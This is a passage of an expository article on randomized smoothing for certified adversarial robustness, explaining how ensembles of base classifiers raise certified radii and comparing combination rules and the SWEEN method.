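# Ensembles of Base Classifiers for Randomized Smoothing

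## How votes under noise become a robustness guarantee

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a provable guarantee against small, hostile changes to its input. It runs the classifier on many randomly noised copies of the input and returns the most common class. The size of the majority is used to compute a distance, and no change smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Since 2020, several research groups have replaced the single classifier with an ensemble, a set of neural networks whose outputs are usually averaged. The votes then agree more often and the guaranteed distance grows, but each noisy copy has to pass through more than one network.

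### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. The work on ensembles mostly measures its size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 1.0 could change one value from black to full brightness, or shift a thousand values by about 8 levels each on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

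Many defenses against such attacks are empirical. Adversarial training, for example, attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the altered images. A good test result shows only that the attacks in the test failed, and stronger attacks have later broken many such defenses. A certified defense proves that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction for a particular input. The largest such size is the robust radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MACER* that computing this radius exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so certification methods use a provable lower bound, called the certified radius.

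Earlier methods found this lower value by analyzing the network's internals, and they did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used it to become the first to certify an ImageNet classifier, with a proof based on differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee now in general use, which gives the largest radius that the votes alone can justify.

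### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The method involves two classifiers. One is the base classifier, f, which classifies each noisy copy of the input. A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and f returns the class with the highest logit. The margin of that class over another is its logit minus the other's, so f returns the same class as long as its margin over every other class is positive.

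The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return under noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is Gaussian noise, independent for each input coordinate, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. The probability that f returns the winning class is the majority-class probability, p_A.

An ensemble of k members, each a network with logits f¹(x), …, fᵏ(x), becomes a base classifier in the simplest case by averaging:

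f̄(x) = (1/k) · (f¹(x) + … + fᵏ(x))

The class with the highest average logit is then the ensemble's single vote on that noisy copy. The theory below applies unchanged, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier f.

### The certified radius

The theorem states that if p_A is greater than one half, then g returns the same class at x + δ as at x for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 norm is less than

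R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.977 to about 2. The radius is therefore zero for an evenly split vote and grows without limit as the vote gets closer to unanimous.

The base classifier f can change its answer abruptly, but the vote cannot, because it depends on a whole cloud of noisy points around the input. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the intuition that a small shift of the input moves the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The answers f gives in the overlap count towards both votes.

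The proof turns this into a number by looking for the worst case. Suppose all we know is that f returns class A on a fraction p_A of the cloud around x, and an attacker then moves the input by δ. Of all the classifiers consistent with that fraction, which one loses the most votes for A? Using an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, Cohen and colleagues show that it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with everything that is not A on the side towards which the cloud moves. For this classifier the share of votes for A after the move is

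Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and the share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). Take σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90. A perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the vote for A to 61% at worst, and only at size 0.64 could it fall to half.

Since the worst-case classifier is possible, no proof could certify a larger radius from p_A alone. The true robust radius of a particular network may still be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier predicts the same class everywhere, yet the formula gives a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

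The formula above also treats all the losing classes as one opponent. A more general version uses the probability of the runner-up class, p_B:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) emphasizes that this version can certify an input even when no class has half the votes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, it certifies a radius of about 0.27σ, while the simple formula certifies none. The simple formula makes the statistics easier because it needs an estimate of only one probability. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes not going to the winner tend to go to a single runner-up, and in that case the two formulas nearly agree.

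### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network nobody can calculate p_A exactly. One can only draw noisy copies and count. Cohen and colleagues do this with a procedure called CERTIFY, which later work on ensembles has largely kept:

1. Draw a small number n₀ of noisy copies, typically 100, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for the winner.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to the guessed class.
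3. From this count compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a value that p_A exceeds with confidence 1 − α. The usual failure probability α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class with the radius σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh samples because the class that wins the first count may lead partly by luck, which could make a bound computed from the same count too high. With fresh samples, the class is fixed in advance, and the number of votes for it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. A wrong guess in the first step does not invalidate the guarantee. It usually gives a bound below one half, in which case the procedure abstains.

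The bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934. It is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. With any smaller p, that probability would be below α. The method uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it remains valid when the vote share is very close to 1, where the radii are largest.

At a noise level of σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a lower bound of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The lower bound is always below the observed share. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the winner, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius 0.63. If 900 of 1,000 do, the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

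With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a radius within which g's prediction does not change. The remaining risk comes from the random sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill.

Certification takes a great deal of computation. On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using a 110-layer network. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds with a 50-layer network. Prediction without a certificate is much faster because 100 noisy copies are often enough. It took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. An ensemble multiplies the computation. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, calculate that 100 members would need about ten million network evaluations to certify a single input if every member processed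 every copy. Drawing the samples in stages and stopping as soon as the result is clear can avoid much of this work.

The same heavy computation is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Seferis and colleagues apply smoothing to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, by having a second model sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. The vision-language model must then generate a whole answer for each noisy copy of the image.

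### The ceiling that sampling sets

The certified radius is finite even when all n noisy copies are classified the same way, because we cannot prove from a finite number of votes that p_A equals 1. In that case the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so CERTIFY can return a radius of at most σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this gives the following values.

| Unanimous votes (n) | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
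|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but that is a loose rounding, and the formula gives about 218,000. At the customary 100,000, the limit is 3.8σ, which no ensemble can exceed, however steady its votes. Only more samples, a higher noise level or a larger failure probability can raise the limit, and the last helps very little.

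A higher noise level also makes images harder for the base classifier to recognize, which lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 classified 77% of the test images correctly, but it could certify none of them at a radius of 1.0, which is above the ceiling of 0.95. At σ = 1.00, it certified 22% of the images at a radius of 1.0 but classified only 47% correctly.

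### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

The 22% in this comparison is a certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the smoothed classifier's accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. The published figures are approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound for one of their ImageNet classifiers and found that the difference was negligible. Test size is a more practical limitation, since many experiments certify only 500 images to save time, and each image then accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

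The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for every input on which the classifier is wrong or abstains. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarizes the whole curve in one number.

ACR is convenient for comparing methods, and most of the literature on ensembles reports it, but it gives far more weight to some improvements than others because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate that, for σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to ACR as raising an input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. They also compare two hypothetical classifiers on a balanced two-class problem. One always returns the same class, so it is right half the time. The other gives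 the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input. With 100 samples, the second has a slightly higher ACR, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 samples, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead for any larger number of samples.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the field should stop using ACR. Their case is strong enough that a gain in ACR alone should not count as proof of a better classifier. Certified accuracies at several radii show where a gain comes from and are safer to rely on when a paper reports both.

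### Training a base classifier for noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images yields almost no certificates. In an input space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every noisy copy lies far from the original, in a region where the training set has no images. A network that classifies clean photographs very accurately may therefore perform poorly on the noisy copies.

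Four training methods recur in the work on ensembles. Gaussian augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) adds noise to the training images, ideally at the same level σ as in certification. Consistency training (Jeong and Shin, 2020, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*) penalizes the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. SmoothAdv (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*) is adversarial training with an attack designed for the smoothed classifier. MACER (Zhai and colleagues) adds a term to the training objective that directly rewards a larger certified radius.

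The choice of training method has a large effect on ACR, training time and accuracy. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, compared single 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Gaussian augmentation reached an ACR of 0.535, MACER 0.668, SmoothAdv 0.707 and Consistency 0.708. Training took under 2 hours for Gaussian augmentation, a little over 3 for Consistency and more than 27 for SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv also classified fewer images correctly at radius zero, 52.6% against 65.8% for Gaussian augmentation. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern more generally on CIFAR-10, where the specialized methods they tested raised p_A on easy inputs and lowered it on hard ones, compared with Gaussian augmentation.

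All four methods aim for a network that returns the correct class on nearly every noisy copy. Even if the network classifies the clean image correctly and its average margin is positive, a margin that varies widely across noisy copies will often fall below zero, and each time it does, a vote is lost. An input with p_A = 0.75 has a radius of only 0.34 at σ = 0.5, and more samples cannot raise it above that, because they only measure p_A more precisely. Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level requires a more consistent base classifier. Ensembles are meant to achieve this without a new training method, by averaging away part of the variation in the margin.

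## Why averaging networks steadies the vote

How many votes a base classifier loses under noise depends on the size of its average margin and on how far the margin strays from that average between one noisy copy and the next. The variance under noise measures the straying. Take a trained base classifier f, an input x and the winning class A. On a noisy copy x + ε, the margin over a rival class i is

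z_i = f_A(x + ε) − f_i(x + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The variance under noise is the variance of the margin z_i over the noise ε alone, with the network and the input held fixed. Each rival class has its own variance, and the runner-up's usually matters most. If the margin follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it falls below zero on 16% of the noisy copies. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 reduces this to 2.3%.

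### Two other variances

Networks also vary between training runs. Two networks with the same architecture, data and training method but different random seeds have different margins, even on the clean image. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 copies of a 20-layer network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25. Their ACR had a mean of 0.435 and a standard deviation of only 0.005, but ACR is an average over hundreds of images, so two runs with nearly equal ACR can still disagree about a particular image.

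The third variance is the sampling error in the estimate of p_A, which *RRISE* (2026) gives as the reason for the Clopper–Pearson bound. Seferis and colleagues approximate what the bound costs. On average over repeated certifications, the certified radius is about

σ Φ⁻¹(p_A − t)

where t is an allowance for sampling error. By the normal approximation, t is about 3.09 · √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) at α = 0.001. More samples shrink t towards zero.

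In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Delattre, Araujo and colleagues address this sampling error. They average a network's scores over the noisy copies instead of counting hard votes, as the standard method does, and use a confidence bound that is tighter when the scores vary less. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, their bound allows for an error of about 0.0063 if the variance of the scores is 0.25, and about 0.0014 if it is 0.01. They cite the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues as earlier work on reducing variance and write that they too aim to reduce sampling variance.

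An ensemble mainly raises p_A itself, and this benefit would remain even with infinitely many samples. The ensemble also slightly reduces the sampling error in the estimate of p_A, because p_A(1 − p_A) shrinks as p_A approaches 1.

The variance of the votes also differs from the variance of the margin. Delattre and colleagues give an example in which a score varies only slightly around a mean exactly on the decision threshold. When the score is converted to hard votes, they split evenly, which gives the largest variance a vote can have. Low variance in the margin therefore helps only if the margin's average is on the right side of zero.

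### Splitting the logits into a clean part and a noise part

Horváth and colleagues explain the effect of averaging with a statistical model of a single input. They write the logits of each member on a noisy copy as a sum:

logits = clean part + noise part

The clean part is the member's output on the original image. It is random only because it depends on the training seed, and its mean over all seeds is c, a list with one number per class. The noise part is the change that the Gaussian noise causes in that output.

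The model assumes that the noise part has a mean of zero, so noise moves the logits without pushing them in any consistent direction. It also assumes that the noise part is independent of the clean part. Horváth and colleagues justify the independence assumption by saying that the clean part reflects the large-scale effects of training, while the noise part reflects the network's behavior close to one image.

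All members have the same architecture and training method and differ only in their seeds, so they are assumed to have the same expected logits and variances. Every pair of members is also assumed to be equally correlated. The covariance between two members' noise parts is a fraction ζ_p of one member's own noise covariance, and the corresponding fraction for the clean parts is ζ_c.

Now consider the margin between class A and a rival i. If s_A and s_i are the standard deviations of the two logits under noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two logits, the variance of one member's margin under noise is

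v = s_A² + s_i² − 2ρ s_A s_i

The last term appears because noise that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. The covariance between the margins of two different members is then ζv, where ζ is short for ζ_p.

The ensemble's margin is the mean of k such margins. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ζv:

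Variance of the ensemble's margin = (k·v + k(k − 1)·ζv) / k² = v · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

The ensemble's variance is therefore (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k times that of a single member. Averaging makes the margin steadier but leaves its expected value at c_A − c_i, because the mean of quantities with equal expectations has that same expectation.

The ratio also equals ζ + (1 − ζ)/k, which approaches ζ as k grows. Ten members cut the variance to a tenth if ζ = 0, but if ζ = 1 the members all react to noise identically and averaging them doesn't reduce the variance. Whatever ζ is, k members achieve 1 − 1/k of the largest possible reduction. Three members get two thirds of it, five get 80% and ten get 90%, so lowering ζ soon reduces the variance more than adding members does.

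The same algebra applies to the clean part, with ζ_c in place of ζ_p. This part of the result concerns variation across training seeds and matters a good deal for interpreting the model's predictions.

### From a lower variance to a larger radius

A certificate depends on p_A, so the variance has to be converted into a probability. Horváth and colleagues first do this without assuming any particular distribution. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean. The ensemble loses a vote to rival i only if the margin over i falls from its mean, c_A − c_i, to zero or below. If the mean is positive, the probability of this is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean. Adding up over all the rivals gives

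p_A ≥ 1 − Σ_i V_i(k) / (c_A − c_i)²

where V_i(k) is the variance of the ensemble's margin over class i. The bound rises as averaging lowers the variance.

This bound is weak, however. With two classes, a mean margin of 1, and a variance of 1, it guarantees only that p_A is at least zero. If averaging halves the variance, the bound rises to 0.5, which is still not enough for a certificate. A rising lower bound also doesn't prove that p_A itself has risen, since margins with an unusual distribution could become less variable and still cross zero more often.

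A Gaussian margin gives a definite answer. With two classes, mean margin μ and standard deviation s, the base classifier returns class A with probability Φ(μ/s). Put into the radius formula, Φ and Φ⁻¹ cancel:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(μ/s)) = σ · μ/s

The radius is the noise level times μ/s, the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. Averaging k members doesn't change μ but divides s by √(k / (1 + ζ(k − 1))), so it multiplies the radius by the same factor. The table uses μ = 1, ζ = 0.5 and a single-network s of 1, and is for the case where p_A is known exactly.

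| Ensemble size (k) | Variance under noise | p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 1.00σ |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.890 | 1.22σ |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.902 | 1.29σ |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.911 | 1.35σ |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.921 | 1.41σ |

The first two extra networks raise the radius by 0.22σ, and the next seven add only 0.13σ.

The gain has a geometric explanation. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the input with gradient g. Noise of level σ gives the margin a standard deviation of s = σ‖g‖, so the radius σμ/s becomes μ/‖g‖, the distance from x to the plane where the margin is zero. The ensemble's gradient is the average of its members' gradients. When those point in different directions, their average is shorter than the individual gradients, so the boundary is farther from x. In this linear case, with gradients of equal length, ζ is the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients.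 Some methods for training diverse members build on this idea.

Because real margins are not linear, Delattre and colleagues use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which also covers curved functions. Under this inequality, the margin's variance under noise is at most σ² times the mean squared length of its gradient. A network whose output changes slowly with its input therefore has a steady margin.

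### How well the premises hold

Horváth and colleagues checked the model on 50 ResNet20 networks and 100 clean inputs, with 1,000 noisy copies of each input. They compared the observed distributions and covariances with the model's predictions. They report excellent agreement at σ = 0.25 and good agreement at σ = 1.0.

The zero-mean assumption weakens as the noise grows. For small noise, a network is roughly linear around the image, so the effects of noise in opposite directions cancel out. At σ = 0.25, the average effect of the noise was very close to zero. At σ = 1.0, it was spread much more widely, so the output on the clean image is no longer a reliable guide to the average output on noisy copies. A network can then have a positive margin on the clean image but a negative average margin under noise.

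Horváth and colleagues also tried a simple fix for this problem, defining the clean part as the network's average output over the noisy copies and the noise part as whatever remains. The noise part then has a mean of zero by definition, and its distribution closely matched the model at both noise levels. The variance ratio is the same under either definition, but the average margin has a different meaning and can no longer be read off from the clean image.

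With the repaired definition, the covariance between the two parts is exactly zero, but this too follows from the definition and is not evidence that they are independent. A network with a large average margin could also have a margin that varies more under noise, and the covariance would still be zero. Zero covariance is enough for the variance formula, but calculating p_A from a Gaussian distribution over both parts requires a stronger assumption, which this check cannot confirm. Horváth and colleagues found very small covariances at σ = 0.25 with the original definition, which is better evidence.

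The modelled covariance matrix looked almost identical to the one observed across all 1,225 pairs of networks at σ = 0.25. This was a favorable test of the modelled correlation between members, though, because the 50 networks differed only in their seeds. With unequal members, the formula fails and averaging can even add variance. If one network's margin has a variance of 1 under noise, another's has a variance of 4, and their correlation coefficient is 0.8, the average has a variance of 2.05, about twice that of the better network alone.

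### Fifty members against fifty times the samples

To illustrate the model's predictions, Horváth and colleagues estimated its parameters for one randomly chosen input at σ = 0.25, using the same kind of network. The clean parts of different members were essentially uncorrelated (ζ_c ≈ 0), as expected for networks trained from independent seeds, but the noise parts were strongly correlated (ζ_p ≈ 0.82).

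In a calculation with 1,000 noisy copies of the input, going from one network to an ensemble of 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Keeping one network and using 50 times as many copies, which takes the same number of network evaluations, raised it by only 28%.

The 28% gain comes from reducing the allowance t for sampling error, which is all that more samples can do. If α had its usual value of 0.001, a gain of this size corresponds to a p_A of about 0.70 for the single network. Certification with 1,000 copies would then return a radius of about 0.40σ on average, and unlimited samples would raise it only to the exact radius of about 0.52σ. By the same reasoning, the ensemble had a p_A of about 0.90.

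The noise part cannot explain most of the 191%. With ζ_p = 0.82, even 50 members reduce the variance under noise by only 18%, which raises the radius by 10% in the two-class calculation. Raising p_A from 0.70 to 0.90 would require the total variance to fall to about a sixth of its original value. Most of that reduction must come from the clean part, which the model includes in the variance of the margin and which shrinks to a fiftieth because ζ_c is zero.

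Once the members have been trained, however, the clean part no longer varies. CERTIFY runs the same set of networks on every noisy copy, and only the noise changes. The model's "single network" is in effect a new network, with a new seed, for each copy, and its votes are less consistent than those of a typical real network.

This can greatly distort the comparison. For example, if a two-class input has a mean margin of 1, and the clean part and the noise part each contribute a variance of 0.5, the model gives a single network a total variance of 1 and a radius of σ. Real trained networks, certified separately, have different average margins, but each has a variance of only 0.5 under noise. Averaged over many such networks, the radius is about 1.45σ, counting wrong predictions as zero. With ζ_p = 0.82 and ζ_c = 0, an ensemble of 50 has a radius of about 1.55σ by either method. The model therefore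 predicts a gain of 54%, while the average gain over a real trained network is about 7%.

On whole test sets, Horváth and colleagues measured improvements in ACR of at most 21%, so 191% is not a forecast of what an ensemble adds to a trained network. Averaging out the clean part still has some value, because it protects against having trained a network that happens to do badly on a given image. Averaging networks also still differs from drawing more samples, which cannot raise p_A.

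### Why the position of the input matters

Horváth and colleagues add that the ensemble's advantage over extra samples is largest near the decision boundary, where p_A is well below 1, and that extra samples help more when a single network's p_A is already close to 1. The next table illustrates this for the two-class Gaussian case, counting only the noise part. It compares two ways of using ten times the usual computation, assuming that ζ = 0.5 and that each vote count is close to its expected value.

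| p_A of one network | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, 1,000,000 copies | Ten members, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24σ | 0.25σ | 0.33σ |
| 0.90 | 1.26σ | 1.28σ | 1.71σ |
| 0.99 | 2.29σ | 2.31σ | 3.04σ |
| 0.99999 | 3.74σ | 4.06σ | 3.81σ |

At a p_A of 0.60 or 0.90, 100,000 samples already measure the vote share to within half a percentage point, so a million samples add almost nothing. At 0.99999, nearly all the votes already go to the same class, and an ensemble of ten can at most raise the radius to 3.81σ, the ceiling for 100,000 samples, whereas taking more samples raises the ceiling itself. With ζ = 0.82 the ensemble's gains would be smaller, but the two options in each row would rank the same.

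The table also shows that "strongest near the boundary" applies to the comparison with sampling. The ensemble's absolute gain in radius is larger at 0.99 than at 0.60, because averaging multiplies the radius by roughly the same factor until the ceiling limits it.

With more than two classes, averaging can also turn an abstention into a certificate. Suppose two rival classes each beat the winning class on 30% of the noisy copies, and never on the same copy, because noise that raises one rival's logit lowers the other's. The winning class has a positive average margin over both rivals, but p_A is only 0.40, so CERTIFY abstains. An ensemble of ten members with ζ = 0.5 reduces each rival's share to about 24% and raises p_A to 0.52, just enough to certify a small radius with 100,000 copies.

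### When the average favors the wrong class

All of these gains assume that the average margin favors the correct class. If it favors a wrong one, a steadier margin means more votes for the wrong class. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves a general version of this for classification without smoothing. The result applies when the members' predictions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the ensemble's prediction approaches a limit as members are added. Under certain regularity conditions, once the ensemble is large enough, each further member lowers the probability of an error if that limiting prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong.

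They illustrate the result with a small neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. They created the ensemble members by switching off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout. As the ensemble grew, accuracy showed no steady trend over the whole test set, but it rose on images where the limiting prediction was correct and fell on those where that prediction was wrong.

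The cross-entropy, a standard training loss that scores the predicted probabilities, improved in both groups. Mattei and Garreau prove that if a loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, the expected loss of an averaged prediction never gets worse with more members. Classification error is not convex, so their result does not cover it. A steadily improving loss therefore does not show that an ensemble is making fewer mistakes, and a certificate depends on which class gets the vote.

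In randomized smoothing, this applies to the clean part, which does differ independently between members. Suppose the true class's margin on some input averages −0.2 over all training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between networks. In the two-class Gaussian case, a single network has a 34% chance of favoring the true class, while an ensemble of ten has only a 10% chance. If the average margin is +0.2 instead, using the ensemble raises the chance from 66% to 90%. Whether averaging improves overall accuracy depends on how many inputs of each kind the test set contains.

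One result from Horváth and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They combined 50 ResNet20 networks trained with the Consistency method at σ = 0.5. Compared with the best single network, the ensemble raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 from 16.8% to 20.0% but lowered it at radius zero from 62.6% to 61.6%. The drop was five images out of 500, so it could also be chance.

Averaging can also enlarge the certified radius around a wrong prediction, because a more consistent vote produces a larger radius whichever class wins. Neither certified accuracy nor ACR reflects this, since both give credit only for correct predictions.

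## How the networks' outputs are combined and weighted

The variance formula applies to one way of combining networks, the plain average of their logits. Horváth and colleagues also describe a more general ensemble, which passes each member's logits through a function h and then multiplies the result by a weight:

f̄(x) = w¹ · h(f¹(x)) + … + wᵏ · h(fᵏ(x))

The ensemble votes for the class with the highest total on each noisy copy. The choice of h and the weights affects the size of the certified radii but not their validity, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier.

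### Four combination rules

- Averaging logits leaves the logits as they are and gives every member the weight 1/k.
- Averaging probabilities first applies the softmax function, which turns a member's logits into positive numbers that add up to 1.
- Majority voting gives each member one full vote for its own top class.
- Weighted averaging gives the members unequal weights, usually learned from images that the members did not train on.

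These rules can give different results even in a small example. Suppose three members classify the same noisy copy. Member 1 gives class B the highest probability and C almost none, while members 2 and 3 both give C the highest probability by a small margin. The logits in the table are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so applying softmax to them returns the same probabilities.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Choice |
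|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from member 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | B |
| Probabilities from members 2 and 3 (each) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 | C |
| Average logit | −1.08 | −1.20 | −2.08 | A |
| Average probability | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | B |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Weighted average logit (weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | −1.13 | −0.87 | −3.09 | B |

Averaging logits picks the same class as multiplying the members' probabilities together. A member that gives a class a probability close to zero can therefore almost rule it out by itself, as member 1 does with C. Averaging probabilities limits each member's effect on a class's score to 1/k. Majority voting ignores confidence, so two members that rank C slightly above B outvote one that ranks B far above C.

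Averaging logits gives more weight to networks whose logits are larger in scale. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten does not change the class it predicts, but makes it count ten times as much in the average. This matters little when the networks differ only in their random seeds, but could matter more when they were trained with different methods.

Other rules exist. In a max-margin ensemble, for example, the member with the largest margin decides alone.

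Horváth and colleagues compared the four rules on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. They ran the comparison once with networks trained with Gaussian augmentation and once with networks trained with Consistency training, each time applying all four rules to the same ten ResNet110 networks.

| Rule | ACR, Gaussian | Accuracy at radius 0 | Accuracy at radius 0.75 | ACR, Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | 0.541 | 83.4% | 42.0% | 0.583 |
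| Average of probabilities | 0.540 | 84.0% | 41.8% | 0.584 |
| Majority vote | 0.529 | 83.8% | 40.6% | 0.574 |
| Weighted average of logits | 0.538 | 83.4% | 41.8% | 0.579 |

The two accuracy columns are for Gaussian augmentation. Most of the gain over a single network comes from having ten networks, whichever rule is used to combine their outputs. A single network had an ACR of 0.450 with Gaussian augmentation and 0.546 with Consistency training. Majority voting achieves 87% of the best gain with Gaussian augmentation and 74% with Consistency training.

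The difference between averaging logits and averaging probabilities is too small to be meaningful, and it changes sign between the two training methods. Majority voting has the lowest ACR with both methods. It falls furthest behind at large radii, where a few misclassified noisy copies are enough to prevent a certificate. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 requires p_A to be at least 0.99865, so the ensemble can misclassify at most about one noisy copy in 740. Unlike majority voting, averaging can still classify a copy correctly when six members are narrowly wrong and four are right by a wide margin.

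### Smoothing before or after averaging

One can smooth an ensemble, or smooth each member separately and average the results. The difference matters for SWEEN (smoothed weighted ensembling), a method with learned weights that Liu, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers via Weighted Model Ensembling* (2020). The results below come from the paper's revised 2021 workshop version.

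In SWEEN's theory, a member f_k returns a list of probabilities, and smoothing means taking their expected value under noise. With weights that add up to 1, the smoothed ensemble is

E[w₁f₁(x + ε) + … + w_K f_K(x + ε)] = w₁E[f₁(x + ε)] + … + w_K E[f_K(x + ε)]

The two sides are equal because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the order of summing and taking expectations makes no difference for expected probabilities. Expected probabilities can also support a certificate, since Salman and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues extended the radius formula to them.

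CERTIFY, however, counts the top class on each noisy copy as a vote. Picking the top class is not linear, so the order now matters. Suppose there are two classes and three members. On every noisy copy, two members give the correct class A a probability of 0.60 and the other gives it 0.35. Each member gives the lower probability on a third of the copies.

| Procedure | Score for A | Radius |
|---|---|---|
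| Expected probability, in either order | 0.517 | 0.04σ |
| Average of the members' vote shares | 0.667 | 0.43σ |
| Vote share of the ensemble | 1.000 | 3.81σ with 100,000 copies |

The average probability for A is 0.517 on every copy, so the ensemble always votes for A, although each member alone does so only two thirds of the time. But if the dissenting member gave A only 0.25, the average would be 0.483 and the ensemble would always vote against A.

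Averaging the members' scores after smoothing can never raise ACR above that of the best member, apart from sampling error, if the radius is computed with the formula that CERTIFY uses. If p is the correct class's score, the radius is the larger of zero and σ Φ⁻¹(p). This function is convex (its graph bends upwards), so the radius at an average score is never larger than the average of the radii. For example, two smoothed members with scores of 0.99 and 0.60 have radii of 2.33σ and 0.25σ, which average 1.29σ, but their average score of 0.795 gives a radius of only 0.82σ. The same limit holds for every input and therefore for ACR, so an ensemble can beat all its members in ACR only if it combines their outputs before the vote.

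### The dispute over SWEEN's certificates

Horváth and colleagues did not compare their results numerically with SWEEN's because they consider its guarantees weaker. They describe SWEEN as an ensemble of smoothed classifiers and object that Liu and colleagues do not account for the confidence level of the sampling or for multiple testing. They therefore think SWEEN can support claims about robustness over a distribution of inputs but cannot certify an individual input with high confidence.

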